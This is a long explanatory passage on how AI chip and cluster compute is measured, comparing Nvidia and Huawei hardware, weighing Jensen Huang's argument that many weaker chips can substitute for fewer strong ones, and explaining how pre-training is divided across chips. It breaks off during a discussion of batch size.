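# Aggregate compute and per-chip performance in frontier AI

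## How the computing power of chips and clusters is measured

Developers train and run frontier AI models, the most capable models of their time, on clusters of thousands of specialised chips, and some developers and countries have much better chips than others. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip designer Nvidia, and his critics are among those who disagree about whether a developer or country with weaker chips can catch up by using more of them, or whether the quality of each chip sets the limit. The dispute is hard to settle partly because "computing power" refers to several quantities, and a cluster can have plenty of one but too little of another.

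### What an AI chip contains

AI chips perform the enormous numbers of multiplications and additions that AI models require, many of them at the same time. Nvidia is the largest designer. By the end of 2025, it accounted for about half of all AI chips sold but over 66% of AI computing capacity, according to *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview by the research group Epoch AI. Nvidia's chip generations include Hopper (the H100 of 2022 and the later H200), Blackwell (the B200 and B300) and, from 2026, Rubin. Its main Chinese rival is Huawei, whose AI chips are called Ascend.

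A chip does its arithmetic on a logic die, a piece of silicon dense with transistors. Manufacturers cannot make a single logic die much larger than 850 square millimetres, so designers now put several in one package. High-bandwidth memory (HBM), made of stacked memory dies, sits next to them and holds the numbers the chip is working on. Logic and memory share an interposer, a base of silicon and copper wiring whose short, parallel connections carry far more data than a circuit board could. A Blackwell chip has two large logic dies and eight stacks of HBM, according to a 2026 Epoch AI report on Huawei's plans. The package also exchanges data with other chips through connections called links.

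A chip's arithmetic speed is measured in FLOP/s, or floating-point operations per second. A petaFLOP/s is 10^15 FLOP/s and an exaFLOP/s is 10^18. Memory bandwidth is the rate at which the chip can read its own memory, in terabytes per second (TB/s), and link bandwidth is the rate at which it can send data to other chips. The arithmetic and memory figures below come from *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025). The link figures count one direction only, so they are half of what chipmakers usually advertise.

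| Chip | 16-bit arithmetic (petaFLOP/s) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Link bandwidth (TB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 (2022) | 0.99 | 3.3 | 0.45 |
| Nvidia B200 (2024) | 2.25 | 8.0 | 0.9 |
| Nvidia B300 (2025) | 2.5 | 8.0 | 0.9 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C (2024) | 0.75 | 3.2 | 0.4 |

Ten Ascend 910Cs match three B300s in arithmetic and, on paper, have a third more memory bandwidth and about 50% more link bandwidth. These totals overstate the advantage of the ten chips, because a job spread over ten chips needs more communication than the same job on three. The ten also have no advantage in price, power or space.

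The three speeds also diverge as chips get bigger, for a geometric reason that Epoch AI takes from Huawei's engineers. Arithmetic units fill the area of a die, while data enters and leaves through its edges. Doubling a die's width and height quadruples its area but only doubles the length of its edges. An H100 can already do about 300 16-bit operations in the time it takes to read one byte from memory. A job that needs fewer operations per byte leaves some of the arithmetic units idle, so faster units would not speed it up.

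### Clusters and the work they do

Engineers join chips at two levels. A scale-up domain is a group of chips with links so fast that they work almost as one chip. The scale-out network is the slower network that joins these domains into a cluster. In Nvidia's NVL72 system, the domain is a rack of 72 Blackwell chips, each of which can send 0.9 TB/s to the others. Each chip can send only 0.1 TB/s outside the rack, so programmers try to keep the heaviest communication inside it. Nvidia sells Hopper chips in smaller domains of eight, while Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 joins 384 Ascend chips in one domain.

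How much this matters depends on the job. Pre-training is the long first training run, in which a model learns from a very large body of data by adjusting its parameters, the numbers that store what it has learned. Inference is running the trained model to produce output, and it has two stages. The model first reads the whole input at once, which is called prefill. It then writes the output one token at a time, which is called decode. Tokens are the units in which models read and write text, each roughly three quarters of an English word. For each new token in decode, the chips must read the model's parameters from memory again, along with stored data about the text so far.

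Prefill therefore does a lot of arithmetic per byte and is usually limited by FLOP/s, while decode does little and is usually limited by memory bandwidth. Huawei designed two versions of its Ascend 950 around this difference, both with the same logic die. The 950PR, with 1.6 TB/s of memory bandwidth, is for prefill, and the 950DT, with 4 TB/s, is for work that depends more on memory. The two have the same peak FLOP/s, so a measure of arithmetic alone would not distinguish them.

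A mixture-of-experts model contains many blocks of parameters, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. This reduces the arithmetic, but the whole model still has to be stored in memory, and when the experts are on different chips, each token's data has to travel between them. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps with little supervision, using tools such as a web browser or a programming environment.

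### From peak speed to useful compute

The specification of a chip gives its peak, the speed it would reach if every arithmetic unit were busy all the time. What goes into a real job is less:

**useful compute = number of chips × peak FLOP/s × utilisation × time**

Utilisation is the share of peak FLOP/s that goes to useful work. Total compute, the figure usually used to compare companies and countries, is the number of chips of each type times the performance per chip, summed over all types.

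A cluster of 10,000 chips, each with a peak of 1 petaFLOP/s, does about 3.5 × 10^25 operations in 100 days at 40% utilisation. A developer whose chips have half that peak needs 20,000 of them to do the same work in the same time at the same utilisation. If utilisation in the larger cluster is only 30%, the developer needs about 26,700 chips.

A buyer of weaker chips cannot change their peak performance, but can use more of them, as far as money, electricity and supply allow, and can run a job for longer. Utilisation may fall as the cluster grows, because the chips spend more time exchanging data and their arithmetic units sit idle until it arrives.

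Some of the loss occurs before any networking. When SemiAnalysis timed H100s on large matrix multiplications, the operation AI chips do best, they reached 70–75% of their 16-bit peak. For the Ascend 910C, Blablová and Rahman start from tests by the Chinese developer DeepSeek, in which the chip reached about 60% of an H100's performance. They arrive at 0.59 petaFLOP/s, or about 80% of the Ascend's own peak. This percentage is higher than the H100's because they take 60% of the H100's theoretical speed. Taking 60% of the speed SemiAnalysis measured gives about 0.44 petaFLOP/s, or 58% of the Ascend's peak. Both estimates are for single chips, and Blablová and Rahman note that large clusters of Huawei chips have had poor utilisation in the past.

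Software can raise utilisation without any new hardware. Epoch AI cites a SemiAnalysis test in which the same Nvidia rack, generating about 35 tokens per second for each user, produced 1,920 tokens per second per chip with one serving program and 9,228 with another. This nearly fivefold difference is larger than most of the differences between chips in the table above. It is also a reason to distrust comparisons that test one maker's hardware with good software and another's with bad.

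### Number formats

Peak FLOP/s means little without the number format, which sets how many bits the chip uses to store each number. The usual formats are BF16 or FP16, with 16 bits and up to 65,536 distinct values; FP8, with 8 bits and up to 256; and FP4, with 4 bits and up to 16. Using fewer bits lets the same silicon do more operations per second and reduces the amount of data to move, but it also makes rounding coarser, and the errors can degrade the model. Halving the number of bits usually doubles the peak speed. The H100, for example, reaches 0.99 petaFLOP/s at 16 bits and 1.98 at 8 bits. It does not support 4-bit arithmetic.

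The B300, in the version Nvidia sells as the GB300, does 5 petaFLOP/s in FP8 and 15 in FP4, three times as many rather than the usual two. The extra speed matters only if developers can use it, and at the end of 2025 they mostly could not, according to *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), a report from IFP, an American technology-policy think tank. IFP knew of no flagship model trained in FP4, and industry experts told it that companies were not yet getting the extra FP4 speed out of Blackwell chips in training. IFP also pointed out that the older Hopper chips can store a model in 4-bit form and calculate in 8-bit. This halves the data they must read during decode, which is one of the main benefits of the 4-bit format.

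### H100-equivalents

Analysts add up chips of different kinds by converting them into H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a public database, divides a chip's peak 8-bit operations per second by the H100's and multiplies the result by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100s. Epoch AI chose 8-bit operations because they are now widely used for inference and for training at the major laboratories.

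Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, measured a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia in H100-equivalents. They counted each B200 or B300 as about 2.5 H100-equivalents and each Ascend 910C as about 0.76. They used satellite images and sales data to estimate that about 113,000 Ascend chips were running there, most of them 910Cs. They converted these to 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval from 36,000 to 141,000. About 32,000 B300s would give the same total.

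The 910C has no native FP8 support, so Epoch AI compares it with the H100 at 16 bits. For a job that an H100 can run in FP8 but a 910C has to run in 16 bits, the ratio of the 910C's performance to the H100's would be 0.38, half the 16-bit figure.

With the B300 the choice of format matters even more:

| What is counted | GB300 | H100 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit or 8-bit operations | 5 petaFLOP/s (8-bit) | 1.98 petaFLOP/s (8-bit) | 2.5 |
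| Operations × bits, at each chip's best | 60 | 15.8 | 3.8 |
| Operations in each chip's shortest format | 15 petaFLOP/s (4-bit) | 1.98 petaFLOP/s (8-bit) | 7.6 |

US export rules multiply a chip's operations per second by the number of bits in the format and call the product Total Processing Performance. This is meant to make formats comparable, and it works when halving the bits doubles the speed, because the two effects cancel out. If halving the bits triples a chip's speed, its ratio to the H100 rises even if nobody uses the shorter format. A ratio of 7.6 applies only to a buyer who can do in 4 bits what an H100 owner does in 8.

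The choice of number format also affects estimates for whole countries. Assuming no US exports to China and no smuggling, IFP put the American lead in compute from chips produced in 2026 at 21 times if Blackwell chips are counted at their FP8 speed, and 49 times if the same chips are counted at their FP4 speed.

A deeper weakness of FLOP/s, in any number format, is that it measures only arithmetic. In *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (2026), Jason Li of Epoch AI tried to correct this for inference with an index that also accounts for memory and communication between chips. According to Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026), a GB300 has about 25 times the capacity of an H100 for agent workloads on this index, but 2.5 times the 8-bit FLOP/s. Part of the difference comes from the links between chips. Each GB300 in a 72-chip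 rack has about 1.9 times the modelled capacity of a B300 in a group of eight linked chips, although the silicon is the same. These capacity figures are modelled estimates for agent workloads and would not carry over to pre-training.

Measuring something other than arithmetic can also narrow Nvidia's lead. Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei had to rely on Chinese-made HBM alone, its output in 2028 would be roughly 1% of Nvidia's in H100-equivalents but 3.2% in memory bandwidth. Nvidia's lead would still be very large, but for work that depends on reading memory it would be about a third as large as when measured in H100-equivalents.

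### Training, serving and holding

Arguments about who is ahead in compute often mix up three questions: who can train the best model, who can serve the most users and who holds the most compute. Only the last can be answered by adding up chips. By that count, the United States is far ahead. It has received 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022, and China has received about 10%, including the chips it makes itself, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Developers rent much of their capacity, so the compute they own differs from the compute they use. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* describes separate estimates of what they use.

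A country can have a large total amount of compute without any one developer having enough useful compute to train the best model. In mid-2025 Blablová and Rahman calculated that China's domestic chips could in theory do 10^28 operations a year, a figure that in effect assumes 100% utilisation. They still thought Huawei's Ascend chips were probably not enough to create leading models, because dozens of developers shared the supply, inference used a substantial part of it, and large Huawei clusters ran at low utilisation.

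Serving users is easier to divide among clusters, since each can answer different people. Serving capacity also depends heavily on memory, links and software, so it can grow at a different pace from total compute. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* found that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold over the year, while its 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold.

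## The case for clustering weaker chips, and the machines built on it

Huang made his case for quantity in April 2026 on the podcast of the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel. In the episode, Patel's *Jensen Huang*, the two argued about whether the United States should let Nvidia sell its chips to China. Patel suggested that Chinese developers would reach dangerous capabilities later than American ones, because by some estimates China could produce only a tenth as much computing power. Huang answered that they could simply use more chips. His argument has five premises:

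- AI work is parallel, so a developer can divide it among four or ten times as many chips.
- Energy can make up for chips. China has abundant electricity and, according to Huang, fully powered data centres standing empty, so it matters little that older chips use more power for the same work.
- Older chips are good enough. Chinese factories can make chips on a 7-nanometre process, which is several manufacturing generations behind the best. Huang called such chips "essentially Hopper" and said that developers had trained most of today's models on Hopper.
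- China makes enough chips. Huang said that Huawei had shipped "millions" and that the country had manufacturing capacity to spare.
- Networking can make up for slow memory. When Patel objected that Chinese chips have much less memory bandwidth, Huang replied that "Huawei is a networking company" and could gang chips together as Nvidia does in the NVL72.

The comparison with Hopper is roughly right on paper. An Ascend 910C has about three quarters of an H100's 16-bit speed and almost the same memory bandwidth. But Huang also told Patel that Blackwell is 50 times as energy-efficient as Hopper. If that held for every job, a developer with Hopper-class chips would need 50 times the electricity for the same work, which would be hard to supply even in a country with spare power. Huang answered that the transistors themselves had improved by only about 75% between the two generations, and that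 most of the gain came from architecture, networking and software. A Chinese designer could work on all of those without better factories.

Huang has a commercial interest here, because if China can get the compute anyway, export controls cost Nvidia sales and achieve little. Patel asked how Nvidia's chips could be so much better than Huawei's if Chinese developers could do the same things without them. Huang said buyers take what they can get, and Nvidia's chips are better because they are easier to program. He does seem to believe that old chips can substitute for new ones. He said Nvidia itself would go back to 7 nanometres "in a heartbeat" if the supply of advanced chips stopped growing for good.

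Huawei adopted the same strategy because it had little choice. Eric Xu, one of its rotating chairmen, said in his September 2025 keynote, *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, that Huawei had no access to the most advanced manufacturing processes, so it decided to look for breakthroughs in connecting more chips. It had been working on the necessary links since 2019. Xu expected mainland China to lag in chip manufacturing for a relatively long time.

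Xu's claims are more modest than Huang's. According to Yicai Global's *China's Huawei to Debut Flagship Supernode at WAIC*, he has conceded that a single Ascend lags behind Nvidia's chips and that the software around it differs, but he is confident that Huawei's products are competitive once the chips form large systems. He also said that existing networking technology provided about a fifth of the bandwidth that Huawei's next systems needed between chips in different cabinets.

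### Two countries with the same total

About a week after the podcast, Nick Corvino replied in *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal*, published in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology. He started with Huang's remark that China makes 60% of the world's "mainstream" chips. That category includes the chips in washing machines and car engines, which are useless for training AI models. Corvino calculated that a country would need two billion car microcontrollers to match 100,000 Blackwells. His figure for Blackwell's speed is about twice the usual one, so the answer should be nearer one billion, but his argument still holds.

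Corvino then imagined two countries, each with 2 million H100-equivalents:

| | Nvidiana | Huaweiopolis |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier chips (Blackwell or similar) | 300,000, in a handful of data centres | 50,000, scattered over several clusters |
| Middle tier | 600,000 H100s and H800s | 450,000 older Hopper variants and Chinese chips |
| Older or weaker chips | 650,000 | about 6.5 million |
| All chips | 1.55 million | about 7 million |

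Corvino concluded that only Nvidiana could build and run the next generation of frontier models, and that Huaweiopolis could not catch up by adding chips.

The example is a good warning against comparing countries by their totals alone, but it is a less fair test of Huang's argument because several things differ at once. Huaweiopolis has chosen to scatter its best chips, which has nothing to do with their quality. Most of its stock is also much weaker than what Huawei sells for clusters. Its average chip is worth 0.29 H100-equivalents, while an Ascend 910C is worth about 0.76. A country with 2 million H100-equivalents entirely in 910Cs would need about 2.6 million chips and could join them in large domains.

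Corvino gave three reasons why Huaweiopolis would fall behind, starting with number formats. A count based on 8-bit operations leaves out Blackwell's extra speed in FP4. He wrote that developers are already training newer models in FP4, but at the end of 2025 IFP knew of no flagship model trained that way. His objection is to the counting method. Including FP4 raises the number of weak chips needed to match a strong one, but that is not a reason why adding them should fail. Huawei's newer Ascend 950 also supports both FP8 and FP4.

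Corvino's next reason was memory bandwidth. He argued that a large part of Huaweiopolis's FLOP/s would be unusable for inference because its chips read their memory too slowly. A 910C can read 3.2 TB/s, against 8 TB/s for Blackwell and over 22 for Rubin. But the 910C is also slower at arithmetic. It has about 4.3 TB/s of memory bandwidth for each petaFLOP/s of 16-bit arithmetic, while a B200 has about 3.6. With the same total compute, a country using 910Cs would therefore have about 20% more memory bandwidth than one using B200s.

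Huang's remark about ganging chips together depends on using all that bandwidth at once. If a model's parameters fill 640 gigabytes, ten 910Cs can hold 64 gigabytes each and, by reading their shares at the same time, read the whole model in 20 milliseconds. Four B200s holding 160 gigabytes each take the same time. Corvino correctly objected that no network can match the speed of HBM, but the network here carries only intermediate results, which are much smaller than the parameters.

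Those results do have to travel among ten chips instead of four, so Corvino's last reason, network bandwidth, is his strongest. Weaker chips can do less work than powerful ones before they need data from another chip, so they wait for each other more often, and beyond some cluster size, adding more of them gains nothing. Corvino also said that slow links could prevent a training run from converging at all. That seems overstated for ordinary synchronous training, in which every chip waits until all the updates have arrived. Slow links make such a run take longer, but the updates stay in sync. How much longer depends on the links, which is where Huawei has put most of its effort.

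### CloudMatrix 384 against Nvidia's rack

In March 2025 Huawei launched the Atlas 900 A3 SuperPoD, a system of up to 384 Ascend 910C chips. SuperPoD is Huawei's name for a very large scale-up domain. The company's cloud division rents out the system as CloudMatrix 384, the name most analysts use. A month later the research firm SemiAnalysis compared it with Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, in Patel, Nishball and Xie's *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (2025). (This Patel is Dylan Patel, the firm's founder.) The table combines their comparison with the specifications of the individual chips:

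| | CloudMatrix 384 | GB200 NVL72 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips | 384 | 72 | 5.3 |
| BF16 arithmetic (petaFLOP/s) | 300 | 180 | 1.67 |
| BF16 arithmetic per chip (petaFLOP/s) | 0.78 | 2.5 | 0.31 |
| Memory capacity (TB) | about 49 | about 14 | 3.6 |
| Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | about 1,230 | about 576 | 2.1 |
| Link bandwidth, one direction (TB/s) | about 154 | about 65 | 2.4 |
| Racks | 16 | 1 | 16 |

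Each Ascend chip is about 31% as fast as a Blackwell, but Huawei uses 5.3 times as many, so CloudMatrix has about 67% more peak compute than Nvidia's rack. Some reports put the lead at 166%, an error that comes from reading "166% of" as "166% more than".

The advantage is larger in memory than in arithmetic. This matters for big mixture-of-experts models, which need a lot of memory but relatively little arithmetic. On these figures, Huang is right that a designer can make up for slow memory by adding chips.

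However, this comparison is between sixteen racks and one. Nvidia's system has almost ten times the peak throughput per rack. Two NVL72 racks, with 144 chips in total, would have a peak of 360 petaFLOP/s, more than the whole CloudMatrix, but they would not form a single domain. A Blackwell's bandwidth falls to 0.1 TB/s outside its rack, while an Ascend in a CloudMatrix can send 0.4 TB/s to any of the other 383 chips. CloudMatrix therefore compares best with Nvidia's system on jobs that need heavy communication among more than 72 chips. It draws about four times as much power as an NVL72.

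### How 384 chips form one domain

Huawei describes the network as "all-to-all", meaning that every chip can send data to every other chip without passing it through a third. The chips connect through switches that pass the data on, so the network doesn't need a cable between every pair of chips, which would take more than 73,000 cables.

Huawei engineers describe the layout in *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025). Each of the 48 servers holds eight Ascend chips, four ordinary processors and seven switch chips. Four racks in the middle of the system hold a second tier of 112 switch chips, in seven groups of 16. Each of a server's seven switch chips links to all 16 chips in a different group. Every second-tier chip has 48 ports, one for each server.

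The resulting network is "non-blocking", meaning that the links leaving a server can carry as much data as the chips inside it can send, so in principle all 384 chips can send at full speed at once. Zuo and colleagues report that bandwidth between servers is less than 3% lower than within one, and that the extra delay is under a microsecond. These are Huawei's own figures, and they don't measure how busy the arithmetic units are during a real job.

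Copper cables cannot connect a system of this size. They carry a lot of data over short distances, but according to Xu they can connect two cabinets at most. Nvidia keeps its domain in a single rack, where copper is enough. Huawei needed optical links between its racks, with a transceiver at each end to turn electrical signals into light and back. SemiAnalysis counted 6,912 transceivers in a CloudMatrix, or 18 per AI chip.

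All those parts cost money, use power and sometimes fail. *UB-Mesh* (Liao, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a paper from another Huawei team, assumes one failure per link every five years when estimating how often a large cluster would break down. At that rate, a system with about 3,450 optical links would have a failure roughly every 13 hours. The job can continue if the network quickly reroutes the data, and Xu said Huawei's newer links detect a fault and switch paths within about 100 nanoseconds.

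Nvidia announced a similar machine in 2022, a 256-chip domain of H100s that also used optical links and two tiers of switches, but never put it into production. Patel and colleagues say it was too expensive, power-hungry and unreliable. Nvidia could drop the idea because it had a better chip coming, but Huawei had more reason to accept the drawbacks.

### The Atlas SuperPoDs: announced, shown and delivered

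Huawei has since planned far larger domains, and press coverage often confuses their announced size with what the company has built. In his 2025 keynote, Xu announced the Atlas 950 SuperPoD for the fourth quarter of 2026. It would join up to 8,192 Ascend 950DT chips in 160 cabinets covering 1,000 square metres, with a peak of 8 exaFLOP/s in FP8. The Atlas 960 would follow a year later with up to 15,488 chips and 30 exaFLOP/s.

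Xu said that the Atlas 950 would have 56.8 times as many chips as Nvidia's next system, the NVL144, and 6.7 times the computing power. The 144 refers to dies, two per Rubin chip, so the real ratio is about 114 Ascends to one Rubin. By Huawei's own numbers, an Ascend 950DT has only about 6% of a Rubin's 8-bit speed. The 910C had 31% of a Blackwell's 16-bit speed. The two percentages are for different number formats, but it is clear enough that Nvidia's chips are improving faster and that Huawei needs many more chips per system to stay ahead in total computing power.

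The Atlas 950 that Huawei exhibited at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2026 was an eighth of the announced maximum size. It had 1,024 chips in 16 cabinets and a peak of 1 exaFLOP/s in FP8, according to 陶 (2026), *从Atlas 950 SuperPoD真机首秀，看WAIC 2026释放的信号*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT168. Two months later, *中 화웨이, 차세대 AI 컴퓨팅 인프라 '성텅960슈퍼팟' 공개* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua, gave 1,024 chips as the existing maximum.

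In September 2026 Huawei said that Ascend 950 SuperPoDs were in commercial use and that it had deployed more than 1,000 of the older 910C systems, up from just over 300 a year earlier, according to TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026). The first cluster built on the 950DT, the version with faster memory, began operating in mid-November and cost about $150 million, according to ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* (2026). On 30 November Huawei's cloud division opened its Ascend 950 clusters to customers abroad, according to TechNode's *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (2026).

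| System | Announced size | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Atlas 900 A3 (CloudMatrix 384) | 384 chips | More than 1,000 deployed by September |
| Atlas 950 | Up to 8,192 chips | In commercial use; 1,024 chips shown in July |
| Atlas 960 | Up to 15,488 chips | 4,096-chip version announced; first chips due in early 2027 |

Xu also announced a "SuperCluster" of 64 full-size Atlas 950s for the end of 2026. It would take more than 520,000 950DTs, but Epoch AI expects Huawei to make only about 320,000 that year.

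Huawei has gone furthest with large numbers of chips, but it is now trying to need fewer of them, and its plan for the successor has changed too. In September 2026 it presented the Atlas 960E, with up to 4,096 chips and a peak of 8 exaFLOP/s in FP8. The 960E matches the peak of the full-size Atlas 950 with half as many chips because the Ascend 960 chip is about twice as fast. The chip's memory will read 9.6 TB/s, more than Blackwell's, according to ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти выйдут в начале 2027* (2026).

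The 960E also uses a different kind of optical link, with optical units a few centimetres from the AI chips, so electrical signals travel only a short way before being converted to light. Huawei (2026) said in its press release that 5,500 of these units replace 48,000 ordinary optical modules, save over 550 kilowatts and double the time the system runs without a fault. Huawei evidently regards the cost and reliability of optical links as a serious limit on how far it can enlarge a domain.

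### Near and distant chips

Epoch AI points out that Huawei cannot build a non-blocking network for a domain of 8,192 chips, so chips that are close together get more bandwidth than chips that are far apart, unlike in CloudMatrix.

Epoch AI bases its account on the UB-Mesh design. Eight chips share a board, and each connects directly to the other seven. A rack holds eight of these boards, and each chip also connects directly to its counterparts on the other seven boards. Each chip can therefore reach 14 of the other 63 chips in its rack directly, and the remaining 49 through one intermediate chip. Sixteen racks, arranged in a four-by-four grid with direct links along the rows and columns, make a pod of 1,024 chips. Larger switches join eight pods into a domain of 8,192.

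Liao and colleagues estimate that UB-Mesh needs 98% fewer large switches and 93% fewer optical modules than a network with full bandwidth everywhere. They justify the design with an analysis of the traffic in training one of Huawei's own models, which has about 2 trillion parameters. About 97% of the traffic came from two methods of dividing the work, which split the model's layers and the input text among neighbouring chips. If nearly all the traffic is local, there is little point in paying for full bandwidth between distant chips. In their tests, training on UB-Mesh was at most 7% slower than on the more expensive network.

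That is a good result for Huawei, but it comes from the company's own simulator, which its engineers calibrated against prototype hardware. It covers only training, and only when the work is arranged to suit the network. Other jobs may send more of their data over long distances.

The hierarchy also makes Huawei's bandwidth figures harder to interpret. In an NVL72, the 0.9 TB/s per chip is available between any chips in the rack, even when all of them are sending. In an Atlas 950, the 1 TB/s figure is how fast a chip can send data *into* the network. If each of the 4,096 chips in one half of the machine sent data at full speed to a partner in the other half, 4,096 TB/s would have to cross between the halves. If the links between them could carry only a quarter of that (a hypothetical figure), each chip would get 0.25 TB/s, less than in the older CloudMatrix.

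Epoch AI notes that Huawei does not publish the bisection bandwidth, which is the capacity between the two halves of the network. Without that figure, nobody outside the company can tell how close the 8,192 chips come to working as one. The software matters a lot because it has to keep the heaviest communication between neighbouring chips.

Nvidia could build a similar hierarchy, but it has less need to because more of a job fits on 72 of its chips. It is still enlarging its domains. Epoch AI expects a 576-chip version in 2028, which would combine copper links inside each rack with optical links between racks.

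### From peak totals to useful work

CloudMatrix shows that Huawei can exceed the peak compute of Nvidia's best 2025 rack, the NVL72, with chips that are less than a third as fast, and Huawei has deployed the system in large numbers. Whether it does as much useful work depends on utilisation. CloudMatrix has a peak of 300 petaFLOP/s against the NVL72's 180, so it matches the NVL72's useful output if its utilisation is at least 60% as high. If the NVL72 runs a job at 40% utilisation, CloudMatrix needs only 24%. That leaves a comfortable margin for a single system, but a frontier training run needs many such systems, and Blablová and Rahman noted that Huawei's large clusters have had poor utilisation in the past.

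Even when the CloudMatrix breaks even, its owner has paid for more than five times as many chips and four times as much power to do the same work. Huang's premise about energy covers the electricity but not the supply of chips. He spoke of "millions", but Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made about 800,000 Ascends in 2025.

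## Pre-training one large model across many chips

Pre-training is a hard test for weaker chips because every chip in the cluster works on the same model and often has to wait for the others. Suppose a developer wants to do 10^27 operations in 100 days, using the 16-bit format BF16. That is about twice the training compute of xAI's Grok 4, the largest run up to then according to Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* The number of chips depends on their peak speed and their utilisation:

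| Chip | Peak in BF16 (petaFLOP/s) | Utilisation | Chips needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia GB200 | 2.5 | 40% | 116,000 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 0.78 | 40% | 371,000 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 0.78 | 30% | 495,000 |

This kind of estimate is crude but roughly right. In *Towards Scale-Up Networking*, Xu, Su and colleagues (2026) used the same formula to estimate that training Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's 405-billion-parameter model from 2024, in 60 days would take 18,478 H100s. Meta reported using more than 16,000.

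At equal utilisation, the developer needs 3.2 times as many Ascends as GB200s. If the Ascends reach only 30% utilisation, the ratio rises to 4.3. How much utilisation falls, if at all, depends on how the developer divides the work across the chips.

### One training step

In each step of pre-training, the model processes a batch of text, usually millions of tokens. In the forward pass, the text goes through the model's layers in order. Each layer multiplies its input by large tables of parameters and passes the results, called activations, to the next layer. The software then compares the model's predictions with the actual text. In the backward pass, it works back through the layers and calculates a gradient for every parameter, which indicates how much and in which direction to change the parameter to reduce the error. The backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward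 pass. Finally, the software updates the parameters, and the next step starts from the new values.

Training takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, because the chips store not only the parameters but also their gradients and the running averages used to update them. Llama 3.1 405B therefore needs 6,500 gigabytes, while one Ascend 910C has 128. To train a model this large, developers combine four ways of dividing the model and the work across many chips.

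Data parallelism makes copies of the model and gives each copy a different part of the batch. At the end of each step, the copies average their gradients so they all make the same update. They do this with an all-reduce, an operation that adds up numbers held on many chips and returns the total to every chip. Each chip sends roughly twice as much data as its gradients contain, however many copies there are. Much of this communication can overlap with the backward pass.

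Pipeline parallelism puts different layers on different chips. Each stage passes its activations to the next, and gradients come back during the backward pass. The transfers are modest and only go between neighbouring stages, but the last stage is idle until the earlier ones have finished. Developers therefore split the batch into microbatches and send them through one after another, which keeps most of the stages busy most of the time.

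Tensor parallelism splits each layer across chips. Each chip holds a slice of every weight matrix and computes partial results, which the chips must combine with an all-reduce before they can continue. Each microbatch typically requires two all-reduces per layer in the forward pass and two more in the backward pass.

Expert parallelism places the experts of a mixture-of-experts model on different chips. At every layer with experts, the chips send each token's activations to the chips that hold its chosen experts and then collect the results. The backward pass repeats both transfers. The load is uneven because some experts receive more tokens than others.

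| Method | What the chips send | How often | Llama 3.1 405B: data sent per chip in one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | Gradients of the parameters | Once per step | 13 GB |
| Pipeline parallelism | Activations and their gradients | Twice per microbatch at each stage boundary | 9 GB |
| Tensor parallelism | Partial results within a layer | About four times per layer and microbatch | 240 GB |
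| Expert parallelism | Activations of individual tokens | Four times per expert layer and microbatch | None (the model has no experts) |

The last column is calculated from the layout Meta reported, in which each copy of the model occupies 128 chips, with 16 pipeline stages each split across eight chips by tensor parallelism. The calculation assumes 16-bit numbers and 16 microbatches of 8,192 tokens for each copy. *ChipLight* (Bai, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) simulated the training of a mixture-of-experts model on 1,024 chips and found a similar order. Tensor parallelism caused the most traffic, followed by expert parallelism, while data and pipeline parallelism caused the least.

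Developers try to keep tensor parallelism inside a scale-up domain for this reason. In the Llama example, a step includes about 500 all-reduces, and each requires a chip to send 0.47 gigabytes. That takes about 0.5 milliseconds at the 0.9 TB/s of a GB200 inside its rack and 1.2 milliseconds at the 0.4 TB/s of an Ascend in a CloudMatrix. Outside its rack, a GB200 with a 400-gigabit network connection can send only 0.05 TB/s and needs 9.4 milliseconds, or half that with the 800-gigabit connections of newer Blackwell systems.

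### More copies of the model

We can compare a cluster of GB200s with one that has 3.2 times as many Ascends, and so the same total FLOP/s. We assume for now that each chip has equally fast links.

The simplest way to use the extra chips is to make 3.2 times as many copies of the model and give each a smaller part of the batch. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, calculated that D copies of a model with P parameters exchange 2P(D − 1) numbers per step. If each copy occupies M chips, this is about 2P/M numbers per chip, regardless of D. Both clusters need the same time for the arithmetic and send the same amount of data per chip, so exchanging gradients takes the same share of the step. Huang's idea of putting more chips together therefore works for data parallelism.

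In practice, link speeds differ between chips. An Ascend has 31% of a GB200's arithmetic throughput and 44% of its link speed within a domain, so the same exchange would take 2.25 times as long on Ascends. This adds little to training time as long as the exchange overlaps with the backward pass.

The developer also doesn't have to split the model much more finely to fit it in limited memory. Xu and colleagues estimate that the parameters, gradients and averages of Llama 3.1 405B fit on 45 B200s or 64 Ascends. Memory therefore requires 1.4 times as many Ascends as B200s, while the arithmetic requires 2.9 times as many. The batch size eventually limits the number of copies, because each copy needs some text to process.

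### The limit on useful batch size

The developer could simply use a bigger batch. A bigger batch gives a more accurate estimate of the gradient, but at some point the extra accuracy is hardly worth anything. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph use a formula from 2018 for the improvement that one step brings:

**improvement = maximum improvement ÷ (1 + critical batch size ÷ batch size)**

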